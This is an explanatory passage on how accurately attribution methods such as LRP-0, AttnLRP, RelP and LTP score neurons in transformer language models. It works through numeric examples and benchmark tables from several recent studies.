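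| Group | Sum of LRP-0 scores | Walks through at least one member | Effect of removing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| A2, B1 | −17 | 3 | 3 |
| A2, B2 | −15 | −17 | −17 |
| A1, B2 | 33 | 33 | 4 |
| A1, A2 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

The group score is exact for A1 and B1, even though A1's own score is thirty times too large. The inflated walk passes through both neurons, so it is included in both scores and in the correction subtracted from their sum, which leaves B1's relevance of 1. In the last two rows, B1 stays in the network and can still switch off, so A1's error remains. No walk passes through two neurons in the same layer, so nothing is subtracted for A1 and A2, and their group score is the sum of their LRP-0 scores.

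## How accurate are neuron scores in transformer language models?

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to activation times weight, so it needs a fixed weight for every connection. Some steps in a transformer have no fixed weights because they multiply activations by one another or divide them by numbers that depend on the same activations. The score of any neuron below such a step depends on how the propagation rule handles that step.

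A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In every layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the end, the model turns the last token's vector into a logit for every possible next token. Researchers usually want to score the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks.

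### Normalisation, activation functions and gates

Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases, loses relevance at layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the numbers in a vector and divides the results by their standard deviation. (Many newer models use RMSNorm, which only divides.) For example, the inputs 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. Any pair in which the first input is larger gives the same outputs, so both gradients are zero, and neither input gets any relevance for the first output, even though that output is 1. In longer vectors, single scores can differ from zero, but they still add up to zero, because multiplying all the inputs by the same positive number leaves the outputs unchanged.

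*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules that researchers use to avoid such losses. The rule for normalisation, from *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), treats the standard deviation as a constant. The first output is then half the first input minus half the second, so the inputs score 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. Setting the first input to zero would change the first output from 1 to −1, an effect of 2, and setting the second to zero would not change it. The rule therefore restores the total, and its scores are closer to the ablation effects but still don't match them.

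Language models also use smoother activation functions than ReLU, mostly GELU and SiLU. Both multiply their input by a factor that rises from about 0 for very negative inputs to about 1 for large positive ones. For an input of 1, SiLU's output is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so gradient times input overstates the output by more than a quarter. The identity rule treats the factor as a constant, so it gives exactly 0.73. LRP-0 has the same effect, because it ignores the activation function.

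The identity rule doesn't help a neuron in A1's situation. If B1 used GELU instead of ReLU, its pre-activation of 0.1 would give an activation of 0.054. A1 would score 16.2, but deleting it would lower the output by only 0.6. The score would still be 27 times too large, because the factor at 0.1 is a poor estimate of the factor at −2.9.

Many newer models have gated neurons in their MLP blocks. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, applies an activation function to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the neuron outputs 6. The gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so gradient times input assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to each, for a total of 12, twice the output. Relevance that doubled like this at ten layers in succession would grow about a thousandfold.

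The half rule gives each factor 3, half of the neuron's relevance. These scores match the Shapley values, because adding the second factor raises the output by 6 and each factor is added second in half of the possible orders. They don't match ablation, because setting either factor to zero would lower the output by 6.

### Two ways of passing relevance through attention

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can attend to. It computes a match score between the query and each key, and a softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. For example, if two tokens have match scores of 1.1 and 0, their weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 4 and 0, the output is about 3.

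Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. The head's output is then an ordinary weighted sum of the values, so all of its relevance goes to them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this version CP-LRP. It has an obvious gap, because the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, get no relevance.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced in 2024, fills this gap by sending relevance down both routes:

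1. Each product of an attention weight and a value splits its relevance equally between the two.
2. The relevance of the weights passes back through the softmax. With $z_i$ for a match, $A_i$ for its attention weight and $R_{A_i}$ for that weight's relevance, the match receives

$$R_{z_i}=z_i\Big(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

3. Each match splits its relevance equally between the query and the key.

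In the example, the value of 4 and its attention weight each get a score of 1.5. The match then gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41. Setting the match to zero would make the two attention weights equal and lower the output from 3 to 2, so its ablation effect is 1.

| | Value of 4 | Match of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 3 | 1 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.82 |

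CP-LRP scores the value exactly but gives the match a score of zero. AttnLRP gives the value only half of its effect and the match even less, and 1.09 units of relevance are lost at the softmax. Gradient times input is the most accurate in this case, although its scores add up to more than the output.

The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP affects the scores of hidden neurons. If a neuron affects the output only by changing which positions a later attention head attends to, CP-LRP gives it a score of zero, and an engineer might delete it. If a neuron supplies the content that the head moves, AttnLRP halves the relevance it gets through that head. In the single-cell models described earlier, neither method of handling attention performed best on every model.

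### Departures from leave-one-out tests

You et al. compared both versions with leave-one-out scores, which come from ablating one input feature at a time. They used copies of BERT-base, an older 12-layer language model, that were trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. The text came from two datasets, SST, which has short passages, and IMDB, which has longer reviews. They masked each token in turn, measured the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with the token scores.

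| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else. Ignoring the queries and keys more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that tokens in longer reviews are more correlated with one another, which would weaken any test that removes them one at a time.

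They attribute much of the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule. When the matches are equal, the softmax still produces equal, nonzero weights, and the rule can count this default behaviour as evidence from the input. The rule also relies on the slope at the current matches. Where attention is flat, that slope may be a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed, the same problem that made A1's score too large.

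To find out where the softmax rule causes the most error, they replaced AttnLRP with CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, changing just the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than changing all twelve did. They conclude that the middle and late layers are the main source of error. Their IMDB results support this less well, because changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while changing the first seven raised it to 0.30.

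The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP leaves out both that rule and the equal split between weights and values. In the example above, the equal split halved the value's score.

You et al. also criticize the equal split itself, because its results depend on the order of multiplication. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the factor 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the factor 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Removing any one factor reduces the output to 0, so each factor's leave-one-out score is 24 in either order. Neither order produces the Shapley values, which are 8 each.

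One experiment tested the effect of multiplication order on AttnLRP's scores, using two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks have the same weights and compute the same function, but they multiply the queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so scores that don't depend on the order can still be inaccurate. The networks have no softmax. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so this experiment doesn't measure how large the problem is there.

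You et al. also removed many tokens in order of relevance and measured the gap between the two perturbation curves, as in the single-cell study (higher is better). On SST, AttnLRP had a gap of 0.83 and CP-LRP 0.79, although CP-LRP had matched the effects of single removals far better. On IMDB, CP-LRP had the larger gap, at 6.75 compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP.

These results show that the treatment of attention can matter a great deal. But they concern the scores of input tokens and, like results for pixels, don't show how accurate the scores of hidden neurons are.

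### Attribution patching and RelP

Activation patching has to run the model again for every component it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on the original input, one run on the second input and one backward pass. For a component with activation $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on the second, the estimate is

$$\hat c=(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

where $f$ is the measured output. If the component is a vector, the formula multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products.

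RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's propagation coefficient $\rho$, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Since $R=a\rho$, RelP's estimate is $(a'-a)\rho$. RelP takes as many passes as attribution patching.

A1 has a gradient of 30, and its propagation coefficient under LRP-0 is also 30. Both methods correctly predict that patching A1 from 1 to 2 will raise the output by 30. They also predict that patching it from 1 to 0 will lower the output by 30, but the output falls by only 1. With the z+ rule, A1's coefficient is 1, so RelP correctly predicts the effect of patching A1 to 0 but predicts a rise of only 1 when A1 is patched to 2. No single coefficient can predict both effects correctly, because the output changes at different rates in the two directions.

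Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads an incomplete sentence such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They made 100 pairs of prompts from templates, swapping the two names in the second prompt of each pair, and measured the difference between the logits of the two names. They then patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models, and correlated the true effects with the estimates from RelP and from attribution patching (AtP).

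| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
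| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and nearly tied in the other, attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The most striking gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. This gain comes from only two changes. RelP holds the scale of each normalisation layer constant and applies the identity rule to the activation functions. The two estimates are otherwise the same in the GPT-2 models, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for the weighted sums and no special rule for attention, and these models have no gates.

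An earlier analysis by Neel Nanda, a co-author of RelP, had found that attribution patching fails in similar places. Vectors in the residual stream are large, so swapping one for another is a big change, and normalisation then makes a linear estimate of its effect poor. Linear estimates can also be unstable at the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, which works almost like an extension of the table that turns tokens into vectors.

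RelP's correlations are much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where they range from 0.549 to 0.622. The same rules reached at least 0.922 in the smaller Qwen2-0.5B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a correlation of 0.95 would hold in models many times larger.

None of these correlations measures the accuracy of a single neuron's score. An MLP output in GPT-2 Large is a vector of more than a thousand numbers, each of which mixes contributions from all the hidden neurons in the block. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the estimates across each vector before comparing them with the effect of patching. Summing is the right way to estimate the effect of the whole vector, but if one number's estimate were too high and another's too low by the same amount, the errors would cancel in the total.

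### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M

A second experiment in *RelP* comes closer to scoring single neurons. It searches Pythia-70M, a small language model, for the parts that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". These parts are neurons in one version of the experiment and features in another. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features, many of which a person can interpret.

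Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the units on 300 sentences and kept those whose scores exceeded a threshold. On 100 other sentences, they replaced all the remaining units with their average activations. They measured how much of the model's behaviour survived as

$$\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}$$

where $L(C)$ is the result with only the chosen units intact, $L(M)$ is the result for the full model and $L(\varnothing)$ is the result with every unit averaged. A score of 1 means that the chosen units reproduce the model's result. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit, because early units often respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

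RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, which needs many more passes through the model, and it did somewhat better on neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating only a few features severely damaged performance, while a similar effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

This is better evidence about neurons than the correlations, because errors in the neurons' scores can't cancel in a sum. It still tests only whether the right neurons scored above a threshold. If 1,500 neurons account for half of the behaviour, most probably contribute very little, and the selection could be good even if many of the scores were off by a factor of two.

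### Tracing a target token back to gated neurons

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents LTP, a method that scores components without a second input. LTP starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and passes it backward through the layers. The result at each layer is an "effective target", the direction in the residual stream that raises the target's logit either directly or through later layers.

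A gated neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w_D$ to the residual stream. With $g$ for its activated gate, $v$ for its content and $t$ for the effective target, the neuron's score is

$$S=g\,v\,(w_D\cdot t)$$

To continue downward, LTP has to send the target back through both factors. With $s$ for the gate's pre-activation, and $w_G$ and $w_U$ for the weights that produce the gate and the content, the neuron adds this vector to the target below:

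$$(w_D\cdot t)\left(\mu_{\text{gate}}\,\frac{g}{s}\,v\,w_G+\mu_{\text{up}}\,g\,w_U\right),\qquad \mu_{\text{gate}}+\mu_{\text{up}}=1$$

The weights also include the normalisation scale, which LTP holds constant. Suppose $g=2$, $v=3$ and $w_D\cdot t=1$. The neuron scores 6, and with equal shares it passes 3 down through the gate and 3 through the content. The ratio $g/s$ has the same effect as the identity rule, and the equal shares are the half rule. In attention, LTP by default gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, as AttnLRP does. LTP is therefore very close to LRP, although Jantsch and colleagues present it as a separate framework.

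LTP had the best overall score for input tokens on all three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. To test components, Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the attention heads and MLP neurons together. They measured how much of the correct token's probability remained when they ablated the highest-ranked components, and how much was recovered when they kept only those components. LTP and attribution patching were both at or near zero on the first measure in every model, so it hardly separates them. The table shows the area under the curve for the second measure, recovery. Known 1000 is a collection of factual sentences. The "heads by activation" ranking orders attention heads by the size of their activations.

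| Model | Known 1000, LTP | Known 1000, AtP | Known 1000, heads by activation | IOI, LTP | IOI, AtP | IOI, heads by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123.5 | 81.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 93.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 136.5 | 120.8 | 92.6 | 127.2 | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 105.2 | 42.0 | 74.1 | 54.9 | 32.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 187.6 | 51.7 | 74.3 | 126.9 | 54.1 | 78.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 143.8 | 107.7 | 92.6 | 172.2 | 104.5 | 94.7 |
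| GPT-2 Large | 191.1 | 230.7 | 74.7 | 112.3 | 142.0 | 78.0 |

LTP beat attribution patching in all five models with gated neurons but lost to it in GPT-2 Large, which has none. On IOI, the crude ranking of heads by activation beat LTP in two of the six models. Jantsch and colleagues note that LTP's recovery curve for Llama-3.1-8B on this task rises very early, with about 0.001% of the components, then falls as components that work against the answer are restored.

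Values above 100 mean that a partial network gave the correct token a higher probability than the full model does. The test therefore rewards rankings that put inhibitors last. In the example, adding neurons in order of their signed LRP-0 scores, highest first, gives outputs of 30 for A1 alone, 22 after adding A3 and 4 after also adding A2, or 750%, 550% and 100% of the full output. The signed ablation effects would produce the same order, so LRP-0 would get the best possible result here despite A1's inflated score. The test is informative about the signs of scores, which many LRP variants get wrong, but provides little information about their size.

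Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching, but only for attention heads. Across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation on IOI was 0.80, and 14 of the 20 highest-ranked heads were the same for both methods. Among the heads with a clear effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. The rank correlation over all heads was 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. This problem would be worse for neurons, which are far more numerous.

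Equal shares were not the best choice for components. On IOI, the overall score for Llama-3.1-8B was about 88 with equal shares and rose to 153 when 90% of a gated neuron's share went through the gate. For tokens in film reviews, changing the same shares improved the score only from 38.3 to 38.9. Jantsch and colleagues kept equal shares for their main results. The 90% setting was the best of those they tried on IOI, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks, but the result suggests that settings tuned on token scores can be far from the best ones for neurons.

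LTP also loses relevance at every softmax, about 2.3% per layer. At the tokens, the total relevance differed from the target logit by an average of 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Scores that add up to zero would differ by 1. Like the relevance lost to biases, this loss may cause neurons in low layers to rank too low when neurons from all layers are ranked together.

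The comparison includes neither AttnLRP nor RelP. LTP's rules are similar to theirs, so its lead over attribution patching may mostly be further evidence for rules of this kind.

### Switching off neurons for one language

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, use AttnLRP to look for neurons that a multilingual model needs for one particular language. Earlier methods chose neurons that are often active on text in that language, which doesn't show that the model needs them. Le and Li instead proceed as follows in Llama-2-7B:

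1. Compute the relevance of every MLP neuron for many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.
2. For each neuron and language, compute the kurtosis of its relevance scores, a statistic that is high when most values are close together and a few are extreme.
3. Rescale the kurtosis within each layer, and select neurons that exceed a threshold for the target language.
4. Set the selected neurons to zero and test the model in all three languages.

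They compare this with LAPE, an activation-based method, and with masking the same number of random neurons. Their selectivity measure is high when the model loses a large share of its accuracy in the target language and little in the other languages.

| Neurons set to zero | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Vietnamese accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | |
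| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| Random, matched to English | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |

LAPE's selectivity was at most 0.034, so its neurons had hardly any language-specific effect. CRANE's best result was for its Vietnamese neurons. Masking them lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for random neurons. The neurons kept most of their selectivity (0.432) when Le and Li masked them in the chat version of the model.

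The sets are much less specific than intended. Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as masking the English neurons (11.0 points). All three tests are multiple choice with four options, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25, so much of this drop may come from general damage to the model. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, which is a fair description for Vietnamese.

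Masking the neurons that CRANE selected for Chinese reduced performance in Chinese less than in either of the other languages, and masking random neurons was about twice as selective. Le and Li's own results therefore contradict their claim that CRANE did better than random masking in every case. In a separate test of open-ended answers, which another language model graded, masking the Chinese set did beat random masking, with a selectivity of 0.458 against 0.142.

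CRANE is one of the few studies that use LRP to choose individual neurons in a language model and then intervene on them. But it tests kurtosis more than relevance. Kurtosis stays the same if all of a neuron's scores are multiplied by 30 or have their signs reversed, so an error like A1's would not affect the selection. Kurtosis also favours neurons that rarely matter. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while a neuron with a relevance of 5 on half of the texts and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, although the model may depend on the second neuron far more. Selecting neurons by their average relevance would test the scores more directly, and applying the kurtosis step to activations instead would show how much LRP contributes to the result.

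### Learning the ranking instead

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, include AttnLRP among the baselines for a method that learns its scores by trial and error. Every component starts with a score of zero. In each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ and turns the scores into a mask of values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$:

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

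Here $s_i$ is a component's score, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is a constant chosen to give the mask values the required total. Components with a mask value near 1 keep their activation, while the others move toward their activation on a second input, as in activation patching. The method then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores have to work for both small and large sets of components.

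On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models, the learned scores did significantly better than every baseline that Arora and colleagues tested, including AttnLRP. This held for whole attention heads and MLP blocks and for the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces the rest with their activations on the second input. It then measures what fraction of the difference between two logits remains, averaged over sets ranging from 0.1% of the components to all of them. Arora and colleagues point out that large sets dominate this average, and that values above 1 at some sizes can offset poor results at others. They therefore added a measure that gives more weight to small sets. They also extended the comparison to single MLP neurons at single token positions in Llama-3.1-8B.

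The learned scores have an advantage over AttnLRP here because they are trained for thousands of steps, while AttnLRP needs one backward pass per example, and because their training task is nearly the same as the one the benchmark measures. They also beat activation patching of one component at a time, even though patching measures each component's separate effect exactly. Similarly, Bauvin and colleagues found that the measured effects of single neurons gave a poor pruning order in image classifiers. AttnLRP's lower performance therefore shows that its ranking is not the best one for choosing a working subset of the model, but AttnLRP could still estimate each neuron's effect correctly.
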